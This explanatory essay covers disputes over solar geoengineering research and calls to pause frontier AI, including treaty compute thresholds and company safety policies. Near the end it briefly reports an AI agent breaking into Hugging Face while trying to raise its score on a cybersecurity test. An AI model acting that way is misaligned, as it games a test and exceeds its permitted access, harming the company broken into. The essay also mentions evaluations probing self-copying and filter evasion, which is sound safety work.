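The outdoor tests that scientists have planned for solar geoengineering were far too small to change the climate, whereas some gain-of-function experiments could start a pandemic. One British team meant to spray water from a balloon, and a Harvard team meant to send up a balloon without releasing anything. Opponents stopped both because they feared that research would make governments or companies more likely to use the technology, and that the hope of a cheap way to cool the planet would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

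### Copying a volcano

Most of the argument is about stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release tiny reflective particles, or sulphur dioxide that turns into them, in the stratosphere, about 10 to 50 kilometres up. Volcanoes do the same. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which cooled the world by up to 0.5°C for about a year and a half. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, popularised the idea of copying this effect.

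Models suggest that releasing about as much sulphur dioxide each year as the Pinatubo eruption did could cool the Earth by up to 1°C. Erbach's briefing for the European Parliament, *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (2026), puts the cost of one degree of cooling at tens of billions of dollars a year, which a large country could afford alone. Suitable aircraft would take about ten years to develop. Cooling could start within months (Lazard, *Planetary Power*, 2026), but climate models give conflicting results on whether some regions would get more or less rain.

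The particles last only one to three years, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. The flights might have to continue for about a century, even with ambitious emission cuts. If they stopped, the planet would warm rapidly over a decade or two, which scientists call termination shock.

A small release can show how particles form and spread, but not what decades of cooling would do to the monsoon. An experiment large enough to show that would amount to using the technology, and even then scientists would struggle to separate its effects from natural variation in the weather. So scientists cannot complete the research before a decision about use.

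### Agreement on use, disagreement on research

Erbach found no country that promotes large-scale use. Public bodies and expert groups differ mostly over research:

| | Research | Large-scale use |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Overshoot Commission, 2023 | Support it | Moratorium |
| EU chief scientific advisers, 2024 | Do it responsibly, and review the evidence every five to ten years | EU-wide moratorium |
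| EU foreign ministers, 2026 | Discuss international rules for it | Moratorium |
| German Environment Agency | Regulate it, with no field experiments | Ban |
| Advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council | Restrict it, with no outdoor experiments | Ban |
| French Academy of Sciences, 2025 | Do none specifically on these methods | Ban |

Some campaigners want solar geoengineering to start soon, but no government has backed their call, so people who want to prevent its use have little to oppose except research.

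### Does research lead to use?

According to the slippery-slope argument, research into solar geoengineering makes its use more likely. To test particles outdoors, scientists have to develop the particles, the sprayers and eventually the aircraft, which a government or company could then use on a larger scale. Research programmes also create experts with a stake in the field, and official reports begin to list the technology as an option. In a severe enough crisis, a government might then use whatever was ready. Opponents compare this with weapons research. In *Three Pathways to Nonuse Agreement(s) on Solar Geoengineering*, VanDeveer, Biermann and colleagues write that states restricted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons research partly because they believed that greater capability made use more likely.

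Direct evidence on whether research leads to use is scarce because nobody has used solar geoengineering on a large scale. Twenty years after Crutzen's article, the field receives less than 0.1% of climate research money by one estimate, and protests have stopped several of the few outdoor tests. Field research can also reduce interest in a technology. Between 1993 and 2009, scientists did about a dozen experiments adding iron to the ocean to make algae absorb carbon dioxide, and the mostly disappointing results reduced commercial interest for years. Opponents could plausibly answer that movement toward use has been slow because they resisted at each step, which makes the slippery-slope argument hard to test.

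Their best example is Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up that is developing its own particles, a system for spreading them at high altitude, and instruments to track them. It has raised $75 million and wants to sell to governments (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). The firm published safety principles in April 2026 but had not disclosed what its particle was, as the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, complained that spring in its commentary *From moratorium to mandate*.

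*Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, published in December 2026, argued that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would need. Kushnir wrote it with three co-authors, including a founder of the company Stardust. If the paper is right, a company would have to develop part of its product before anyone had decided whether to use it, which is the kind of slippery slope that opponents of research describe.

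Stardust is weaker evidence against publicly funded research, because it is privately funded and aimed from the start to build something it could sell. It does not show that climate modelling turns into a product. Opponents think the distinction between public and private work will not last. *Solar geoengineering for profit*, an article from the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, an academics' campaign against the technology, argues that companies and politicians will take over whatever scientists develop, regardless of the scientists' intentions. Supporters of public research conclude instead that without it, governments would have to rely on what Stardust tells them.

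### Does it weaken emission cuts?

"Moral hazard" and "mitigation deterrence" are names for the fear that a possible fix will reduce the effort to cut emissions. Erbach cites a behavioural experiment with almost 2,300 participants, in which information about solar geoengineering did not change people's behaviour or the climate policies they said they supported. There is also no evidence that the prospect of the technology is causing emissions to keep rising.

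This is reassuring about ordinary people, but governments and fossil fuel companies have more to gain from delay, and an experiment on the public cannot show how those groups will behave. In Legal Planet's *Should There Be a ‘Non-Use’ Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?*, the researcher Duncan McLaren argues that exaggerated promises about removing carbon dioxide from the air have already helped commercial interests resist the phase-out of fossil fuels. Carbon removal is a different technology, and it is hard to know how much of the delay would have happened without those promises, but this is evidence about the people whose behaviour matters most.

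The two fears justify different rules. Fear of a slippery slope mainly supports limits on engineering, patents and outdoor tests. Fear of reduced effort to cut emissions can be a reason to oppose anything that makes a cheap fix sound plausible, including computer models and international reports, which release nothing into the atmosphere. The French Academy of Sciences opposed research on these methods partly because it might discourage emission cuts.

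### Harmless tests that never took place

The 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity was meant to keep research separate from use. Its exception covers only small studies in a "controlled setting" that are needed to collect specific data and have been assessed for their environmental effects. The decision does not specify how small a study must be, or whether the open air can count as a controlled setting. The treaty's members reaffirmed the decision in November 2024, but the United States, where much of the research takes place, is not a member.

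The British test belonged to a project called SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering. In 2011 its team planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk, to learn how such a hose behaves in the wind. Campaigners, including ETC Group, objected, and the public bodies funding the project postponed the test so that the team could consult more people. In 2012 the project's leader cancelled the test, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that people involved in the project had filed on related technology.

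Scientists on Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) eventually wanted to release up to about two kilograms of chalk dust and measure how it behaved. In 2021 they planned a first flight from northern Sweden that would only test the equipment. The Saami Council, which represents organisations of the region's Indigenous people, asked them to stop, and the project's own advisory committee recommended waiting until the scientists had talked to people in Sweden. The flight never happened, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. That year the city council of Alameda, California, stopped researchers from spraying sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier.

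All three tests would have been easy to approve if physical danger were the only concern. But Schäfer and Low argue in *Asilomar moments* (2014) that what counts as a risk depends on the story people come to tell about a technology. The debate over recombinant DNA narrowed early to technical risks, which existing safety procedures could largely address. The debate over climate engineering was widening to include social, political and ethical questions. They conclude that even a harmless field test needs additional governance, because the concerns it raises go beyond its immediate effects.

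They identify a limit of graded control. A scheme that grades experiments by physical hazard would have put the water spray in its lowest category, but the objectors wanted to know who would own the technology, who had agreed to it, and what it was for. *Taking it outside*, a study of opposition to 21 early climate experiments since the 1990s, likewise treats such tests as places where people argue over how to govern a technology. But nobody has shown how much extra governance is enough, and no test will ever go ahead if people must first settle who may control the climate.

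### The non-use proposal

In January 2022 Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, in *Solar Geoengineering* (2022), called for an international non-use agreement. They argued that the technology is "not governable in a globally inclusive and just manner" in the current political system. Governments would make five commitments:

- to stop their funding agencies from supporting development of the technology;
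- to ban outdoor experiments in areas under their control;
- to refuse patents, including patents on supporting equipment such as modified aircraft;
- not to use the technology if somebody else develops it;
- to oppose making it a policy option in international bodies, including in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science panel.

More than 600 academics from 65 countries had signed the accompanying letter by January 2026, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Who opposes solar geoengineering*. Other researchers responded in 2023 with two letters, one titled "Call for Balance" and the other supporting research. In the master's thesis *Emerging Anticipatory Governance of Solar Geoengineering*, Bruggink (2024) argues that such expert groups already influence the field without any legal authority, because they affect whether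 research on the subject seems normal.

People disagree about whether the proposal is a research ban. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes it as a call to end public funding for scientific research. The campaign says it targets only the path from research to a working technology. McLaren, who signed the letter, agrees that it does not reject legitimate research but concedes that it leaves unclear where research ends and development begins. One reader commented that few climate scientists would spend time on research if its development could not get public money and the IPCC could not assess it.

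The agreement's text allows computer modelling. But governments rely heavily on the IPCC to interpret the science, so the last commitment could keep the results from the people who need them. It could also mean only that the IPCC may report side effects but not present the technology as an option. Supporters could clarify which they mean in a sentence or two.

### The best case on each side

The strongest argument for non-use is that research cannot answer the most important questions, such as who chooses the world's temperature, what to do for a country that loses its rains, and how to keep the aircraft flying through a century of wars and elections. *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), written by members of the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign, argues that these are political problems that better models and more experiments cannot solve, and that precaution puts the burden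 of proof on those who want to develop the technology. As a precedent, it cites the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, which did not stop progress in chemistry and biology.

Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024) respond that rejecting public research and discussion would deprive future governments of the knowledge they need to limit climate risks safely and fairly, whether they use the technology or reject it. Countries' current climate plans, even if fully carried out, would lead to about 2.4°C of warming, and a government might one day turn to cooling in desperation. The effects depend on where and when it releases the particles, so a government that acted without this knowledge could do much more harm.

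The campaign responds that the dangers of warming justify cutting emissions but not a second intervention in the climate. The campaign is right that governments should cut emissions first, but its response leaves open what a country should do if other countries' cuts fall short.

If the world is too divided to govern the use of solar geoengineering, it may also be too divided to enforce a ban. VanDeveer and colleagues suggest that a norm could spread without a single global treaty, through campaigners, regional groups, or a club of willing states that others join later. They cite the treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which the United States never joined but which, they say, still pushed American policy towards restraint. That influence had limits, since the United States agreed in 2024 to send such mines to Ukraine. A more basic problem with the comparison is that each country that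 gives up landmines makes some people safer, while a single large country could alter everyone's climate even if all the others had renounced solar geoengineering.

Parson and colleagues' alternative to non-use is to compare the technology's risks with those of climate change, treat research and use as separate governance problems, report uncertain and conflicting results even-handedly, bring more of the world into the discussion, and "harness normalization" for better assessment and rules. Their opponents fear exactly this normalisation, as a slippery slope from research to use. It might lead to good rules, but in their abstract they do not explain what would stop it from leading to use instead.

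### Governments choose sides

In 2019 Switzerland and other countries asked the UN Environment Assembly for an assessment of geoengineering and how to govern it. According to McLaren, the United States blocked the request with support from Saudi Arabia. In February 2024 Switzerland led a more modest proposal for an expert group on solar geoengineering, but it also failed to win consensus. Kerry, Gupta and Hughes, who support non-use, report that some countries in the Global South called for a non-use agreement during the talks.

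In 2024, African countries wanted any resolution to acknowledge their environment ministers' decision of August 2023, which called for "a global governance mechanism for non-use". Mexico wanted the assembly to condemn unauthorised experiments. The non-use campaign credits Pacific island states with stopping a resolution that it considered too permissive. So the assembly failed to agree in 2019 because some powerful countries did not want international oversight, and in 2024 partly because other countries thought an expert group would make the technology respectable. In July 2025 the African ministers, who represent all 54 countries on the continent, repeated their call.

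Mexico announced a ban on solar geoengineering experiments in January 2023, after an American start-up, Make Sunsets, launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Baja California without permission. The company sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions, though it releases too little to affect the climate. By May 2026 four American states had banned solar geoengineering experiments and fourteen more were considering bans. Some of the support for these laws came from people who believe the false theory that ordinary aircraft trails are secret chemical sprays, so the laws are poor evidence that voters have weighed the arguments about research.

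The European Union took a narrower position on 21 April 2026, when its foreign ministers called for a moratorium on use, close monitoring, and full application of the precautionary principle. They also promised to keep discussing international governance, including the governance of research. The Centre for Future Generations welcomed this but warned that a moratorium on deployment should not become a moratorium on research. It noted that the EU had spent less than €7 million on stratospheric aerosol research in more than a decade and could not detect another country's tests.

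In May the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published *Solar Radiation Modification* (2026), a working paper subtitled "Scientific evidence does not support SRM as a viable climate solution". The campaign for non-use welcomed that finding but complained that the rest of the paper favoured more research, including outdoor experiments. Supporters of research made nearly the opposite complaint. In SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts*, Michael Thompson, who runs an organisation that works on research governance, praised the paper's detailed proposals but said the title did not match them.

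The most useful criticism came from Kwesi Quagraine, a Ghanaian climate scientist whose work the paper cites. He distinguished between saying that the evidence is insufficient to justify use and saying that it shows the technology is not viable. He warned that if the two claims were treated as the same, African scientists could lose their research funding while the debate continued without them. None of the five experts whom SRM360 quoted supports a non-use agreement, so it is not surprising that they agreed about the title. But Quagraine's distinction holds whichever side one takes. Readers who saw only the title would think that the UN had settled the question, although the paper called for more research.

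### What the opponents are worried about

Bruggink, Gupta and colleagues (2026) collected policy documents, declarations and academic statements to find out why governments, campaign groups and scholars oppose solar geoengineering. They identified eight reasons:

- its risks and uncertainties;
- its failure to address the cause of climate change;
- the danger that it will delay emission cuts;
- probable breaches of international law;
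- the reinforcement of unjust power relations;
- the belief that nobody could govern it;
- the arrogance of trying to engineer the climate;
- the violation of the Earth's integrity.

Governments tend to stress law, precaution and the danger of delaying emission cuts. Campaign groups more often talk about colonial history, injustice and the integrity of the Earth, and academics about geopolitics and whether anyone could govern the technology. The study also found that the phrase "non-use" was spreading among all three groups. Gupta and Biermann, who co-wrote it, helped to launch the non-use proposal, so they have an interest in showing that opposition is broad and growing. The study is still a useful record of the reasons opponents give.

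People's stated reasons for opposing research may not be their main ones. Davies (2026), in *Ideological divides around solar radiation modification geoengineering*, compares three explanations for opposition: fears about safety, reduced effort to cut emissions, or governance; confidence that emissions will fall quickly; and concern about the kind of society the technology might create or sustain. Davies finds the last most plausible. If that is right, another safety study would persuade few opponents, because someone who wants climate change to force an end to an economic system they consider unjust has reason to object even to a perfectly safe technology.

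On a mailing list for supporters of cooling, Simmens (2026), in *Why do actors oppose the development and use of solar Geoengineering technologies*, urged colleagues to answer the eight reasons for opposition. The climate scientist Michael MacCracken replied that many of the objections arose decades ago against schemes, such as melting the Arctic, to change the natural climate to reach resources or benefit society, whereas the aim now is to keep the climate close to its natural state. He also complained that few opponents say what they would do if emission cuts fail. The change of purpose weakens the charge of arrogance, but it doesn't reduce the risk of termination shock or settle who would be in charge.

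### Proposals between a research ban and a free hand

*Governance and Policy Resources*, from the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, sets out the case for restricting research and the case for enabling it, then suggests moving beyond both by separating research from decisions about use. Several proposals try to do this in practice.

In 2013 Edward Parson, who later co-wrote the case against non-use, and the physicist David Keith proposed two size thresholds for interventions in *Science*. Governments would declare a moratorium on any intervention above the larger threshold, set around the size at which it might detectably change the climate. Below the second, far smaller threshold, research could proceed with proper oversight. They measured size by how much an intervention changes the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it emits, which allows regulators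 to compare different methods.

Suppose regulators banned sulphur dioxide releases above 10,000 tonnes a year and allowed those below one tonne (both figures are invented). Harvard's two kilograms of dust would fall well below the lower limit, and a release the size of Pinatubo's would fall far above the upper one. A 100-tonne experiment would fall in between. The proposal left decisions about that range for later, which was sensible because nobody was asking to run experiments of that size and the right decision would depend on the results of the small ones.

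The two thresholds fall short because they cover only physical effects. SPICE's water spray would have passed easily despite the patent dispute. The upper threshold partly addresses the concerns of people who fear use of the technology, but the lower one does little for those who think any field test normalises it.

McLaren and Corry argue in *Solar geoengineering research faces geopolitical deadlock* (2025) that the "science first" approach, which allows research now and leaves the rules for later, has failed. Countries already seem to agree that nobody should use the technology, so McLaren and Corry suggest formalizing that agreement first, which might make coordinated and responsible research possible. Opponents would then have less reason to treat every experiment as preparation for use. In his article on the non-use letter, McLaren prefers a moratorium to a permanent ban and says that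 good research might change his mind.

This seems the most promising of the proposals because it deals directly with the slippery slope, but it depends on people believing the promise. A government could withdraw from the deal after others had relied on it, and by then research might have made the technology easier to use. A deal might also have to restrict some engineering work, which could drive away the research supporters it needs.

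McLaren's model is the regulation of ocean fertilisation, which means adding iron to the sea to make algae grow. In 2008 the members of the London Convention and the London Protocol, two treaties on dumping waste at sea, agreed to allow it only for legitimate scientific research. In 2010 they adopted a procedure for deciding what qualifies. Officials first check whether the project would add to scientific knowledge, whether independent experts have reviewed it, whether the researchers will publish the results, and whether anyone stands to profit directly. If the project passes, they assess the site, the material and the likely harm to marine life, then decide whether to allow the experiment and how the team must monitor it.

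The procedure addresses some concerns that a physical threshold misses, because assessors consider money and openness before harm. The profit test would rule out selling cooling credits or anything similar. But the procedure isn't binding, and in 2012 a company put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the sea off western Canada despite the 2008 agreement. Governments adopted a binding amendment in 2013, but more than a decade later too few had ratified it for it to take effect. The treaties also apply only to the sea, so they don't cover particles that aircraft release into the stratosphere.

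On 24 February 2026, scientific and campaign organisations announced a voluntary scheme called the Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform. According to the American Geophysical Union, AGU (2026), it will offer a charter of basic expectations and "red lines", public disclosure of plans and funding, independent scientific review, and guidance on seeking the consent of affected communities. It will cover computer models and laboratory work as well as outdoor tests, with requirements that vary by type of research. The partners planned to launch it in July 2026. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which is spending £56.8 million on climate cooling research, intends to be the first institution to adopt it.

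The platform addresses Schäfer and Low's point better than a physical threshold does, because it covers funding, consent and purpose. But it neither authorises nor prohibits research, so a funder that ignores it faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. It is also based on the assumption that well-conducted research should continue, which supporters of non-use dispute.

Erbach describes two further ideas. One would conduct outdoor research in stages, using small quantities of particles, much as doctors test a medicine on a few people before many. The other, from the Centre for Future Generations, would combine a public register of research and funding with satellite monitoring. A register would help whichever side is right, because even enforcing a ban requires finding out who is breaking it.

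### Why none of them is binding and general

No existing treaty quite covers solar geoengineering. The UN climate convention deals with greenhouse gases, and solar geoengineering has never been on its formal agenda. Another treaty bans changing the environment for military or hostile purposes, which does not cover an attempt to cool a warming planet. The decision under the biodiversity convention comes closest, but it is not binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention.

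The lack of an agreement also suits both sides fairly well. Supporters of research can work in countries that allow it, and opponents can stop individual tests and keep the UN from endorsing the technology. In a compromise, supporters would have to accept limits on work that is now legal, and opponents would have to accept some field research as legitimate, which many of them see as the first step toward deployment. The UN Environment Assembly works by consensus, so a few determined countries can prevent a deal there.

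Private funding may make the default harder to accept. Stardust, a company that plans to sell to governments, doesn't need the support of a UN expert group, and the voluntary platform's rules will apply to it only if it agrees to follow them. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents attended a summit on climate intervention in Iceland, and Heatmap reports that they were still divided over money, governance and deployment.

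## What do calls to pause AI ask for, and what lies between a pause and a race?

Nobody has used solar geoengineering on a large scale, but millions of people were already using AI chatbots when thousands of researchers and business leaders called for a pause in March 2023. The main proposals would leave existing systems running and stop companies from building stronger ones. They differ widely on how much stronger a system must be to be covered, how long the pause would last, and which countries would have to take part. By late 2026 the AI developer Anthropic had held back a training run, the release of new models and some uses of them inside the company, but its head, Dario Amodei, still rejected a pause.

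### Six months, two conditions, or decades

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules. As a precedent, the signatories cited society's pause on gain-of-function research, which in the United States had stopped only some federal funding.

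None of the leading laboratories paused. The request was also weaker than it sounded. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander reports a common view that companies needed more than six months of preparation before training their next big models anyway, so they could have agreed without giving up much. They could then have resumed with little settled. The signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only when confident that the risks were manageable, but they did not make this a condition for ending the pause.

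In the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the same institute organised in October 2025, tens of thousands of people asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at all mental tasks. The prohibition would have no fixed end date and would be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable and with "strong public buy-in". No company sells a superintelligence, so the prohibition would not remove any product from the market. The statement does not specify who would judge the consensus, or how close to superintelligence a company could go before it had to stop.

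The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, filled in many of these details in its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts AI training according to the number of arithmetic operations it uses (usually called FLOP or "compute"). Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring, and below 10²² it would need neither. The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier when it appeared in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit.

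Inspectors would enforce this by tracking AI chips. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ training operations per second. A hidden cluster of 16 running at half speed would pass the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because these let a developer do more with the same chips.

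| | Open letter, 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | MIRI draft treaty, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| What continues? | Other AI development | Anything short of superintelligence | Use of current models, and smaller training runs |
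| For how long? | At least six months | No date | Possibly decades |
| Whom does it bind? | All laboratories, at first by consent | Not specified | All countries, under American and Chinese leadership |
| What ends it? | The date | Scientific consensus and public support | Safe methods; a council led by the two powers governs the treaty |

### A mutual pause, heard as surrender

The word "pause" confused even people who agreed that AI was dangerous. In September 2023 Ben West, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, hosted an online debate among such people, and Alexander sorted their positions into five groups:

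- a simple pause, as in the March letter;
- a "surgical" pause, just before AI becomes dangerous and for as long as the leading developers can afford;
- a regulatory pause, until an agency exists that can approve or refuse new models;
- a total stop;
- no pause.

A supporter of the surgical pause would have opposed a halt in 2023 because it would have used up a limited lead too early. David Manheim, who had argued for the regulatory version, said afterwards that the terms were misleading and that many opponents were against something supporters were not proposing.

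Years later, Alexander returned to the problem in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an invented dialogue on Astral Codex Ten. A supporter of a pause proposes that America and China negotiate one that each can verify. An opponent replies that America cannot pause unilaterally. The supporter offers to discuss whether China would agree, whether it would cheat, and what the downsides of a pause would be, but the opponent gives the same reply each time. Alexander then quotes real campaigners. Pause AI, an activist group, wants a treaty that China also signs. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

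Alexander wrote both parts, so the dialogue isn't evidence of how often this happens. But Amodei makes a similar move in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That is a good reason not to pause alone, but it has little force against a pause that China has joined and that inspectors can check. He also gives two reasons that apply to any pause: the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. He wants talks with China about safety, but in that passage he does not discuss a mutual pause separately from a unilateral one.

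Alexander's claim that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause is a little too strong. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants America to pause its AI research as soon as possible, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The pause is meant to gain time and show China that the offer is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. The plan therefore begins with a unilateral pause but includes conditions for ending it, which someone who hears only "pause now" would miss.

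Critics sometimes understand a proposed pause but doubt the motive behind it. Anthropic has floated a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, which would require the leading laboratories to join and a credible way to show that they had slowed. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai took the proposal at face value and kept its conditions, describing a pause that laboratories in several countries would begin together. We can't infer the Chinese government's view from one academic analysis.

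### The case for carrying on

The argument from competition is strong, and MIRI's researchers accept much of it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a joint pause with China might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide. The developers who care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so a poorly enforced pause could put the least careful developers ahead.

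In a comment under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley puts rough numbers on the case against stopping alone. Suppose a careful company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly, and 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a disaster more likely. The reasoning is sound for a single company, but every leading company can see itself as the careful one, and then all of them carry on. If a shared slowdown would raise the chance to 90%, each company's sensible decision leaves everybody worse off. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

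Delaying AI could also do harm. Amodei, who started out as a biologist, expects AI to speed up medicine and reduce poverty, so a delay would make some people wait longer for new treatments. Alexander guesses that AI has about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but that without AI there is a better than even chance that humanity will be dead or in steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. He still favours short, well-timed pauses. His estimates are one person's guesses, but advocates of a long halt still have to address the dangers of a world without AI.

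Nora Belrose, the main opponent of a pause in the 2023 debate, argued that it would hurt safety research, because researchers learn to control AI by experimenting on advanced models, and theorising before such models existed had led the field to dead ends. She also expected a pause to drive work to countries that had not joined, to make lifting it a political fight, and to leave loopholes, since a company could train a model that was smaller than the limit but more efficient.

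A pause could also make progress more sudden. Chips keep improving while training stops, so when training resumes, companies can jump straight to much larger models. People call this a compute overhang. Small steps are safer because developers can find faults in each model before they build the next.

The overhang argument applies to a pause that leaves chip production and purchases alone. The draft treaty tracks both, which would reduce but not remove the jump after a pause. The need for strong models is a reason to pause later, and it assumes that companies will spend the extra time on safety. A company that uses each new model mainly to build the next one cannot rely on this argument. Competition is the hardest objection, and campaigners have no proof that China would agree or that inspectors would catch cheating. But this objection is about whether a mutual pause is achievable, and someone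 has to propose one to find out.

### Tests that trigger a stop

A conditional pause lets work continue until tests show that a model can do something dangerous, then halts it until the developer has adequate safeguards. An evaluator might ask a model to break into a computer or copy itself to another machine. Nobody has to give anything up until a model succeeds at such a task, which is why far more people can support a conditional pause than an immediate halt. Safety researchers also get stronger models to study.

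Several companies wrote versions of this into their policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy with "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. The biosafety levels resemble the P1 to P4 levels in the 1976 recombinant DNA rules. Models with more dangerous abilities would need stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities required safeguards it did not yet have. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks.

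In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the world could end up less safe. The company now also publishes goals with target dates. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one from that month, which was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. A goal like this is easier to check than a vague promise of caution, but missing it does not by itself require a pause, as the old commitment would have.

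The withdrawal is evidence against relying on company frameworks in place of law. Anthropic's 2023 commitment was easy to keep while its models were far from the higher levels, and the company gave it up as competition made it harder to keep. A government rule that bound every developer would remove the reason Anthropic gave for withdrawing.

A rule would still need reliable tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the abilities most important for automating AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Once models can do almost everything in a test, evaluators cannot tell whether a new one is slightly over the threshold or far beyond it. Lifland thinks that blocking models when they reach a certain ability is the wrong way to slow development at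 present. He expects disputes over whether a model has reached that ability, whoever decides, though he would rather the government decide than the companies.

### The other Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar, the site of the 1975 recombinant DNA conference, to agree on principles for AI. The meeting produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. Under one, developers should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. Under another, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

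The biologists had matched types of experiment to specific barriers. The AI principles contain no levels, tests or list of measures, so a developer can endorse them without changing anything. There was less pressure to be specific in 2017 because the AI researchers could carry on working without such an agreement, while the biologists had already halted some experiments and needed to agree on terms before they could restart.

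They also lacked a body like NIH, which turned the 1975 proposals into conditions on grants. Private companies, which NIH's rules did not bind, pay for most frontier AI work. Nine years after the 2017 meeting, developers are still arguing about what strict control of self-improving AI would mean in practice.

### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which AI models carry extra duties. It is easier to measure than danger, and a company can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models above 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual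 revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also uses 10²⁶, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

All three are reporting and safety rules, and none forbids training above the line. They are closer to what Cambridge required of its laboratories than to the MIRI treaty.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). So the thresholds in California and New York would not cover most of the year's models from one of the world's leading developers. In July an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. Sam McCandlish,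 an Anthropic co-founder, said the incident fell outside the 10²⁶ threshold, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, the same as Europe's. McCandlish expected the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he thinks the company trains more efficiently. That makes its advice more credible than what companies usually say about their own regulation.

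However, Vladimir Nesov, replying to a worried post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with even one such model remains subject to California's law, although many of the law's duties apply only to models above that threshold.

Thresholds also weaken with time, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. One widely used estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold each year. An analysis in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at between 16 and 60 times for recent models. Suppose that an ability costs 10²⁶ operations this year. Next year it would cost about

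- 3 × 10²⁵ if costs fall threefold, which is below California's line but above Europe's;
- 6 × 10²⁴ if they fall 16-fold, which is below both;
- 2 × 10²⁴ if they fall 60-fold, which is barely above the limit in MIRI's treaty.

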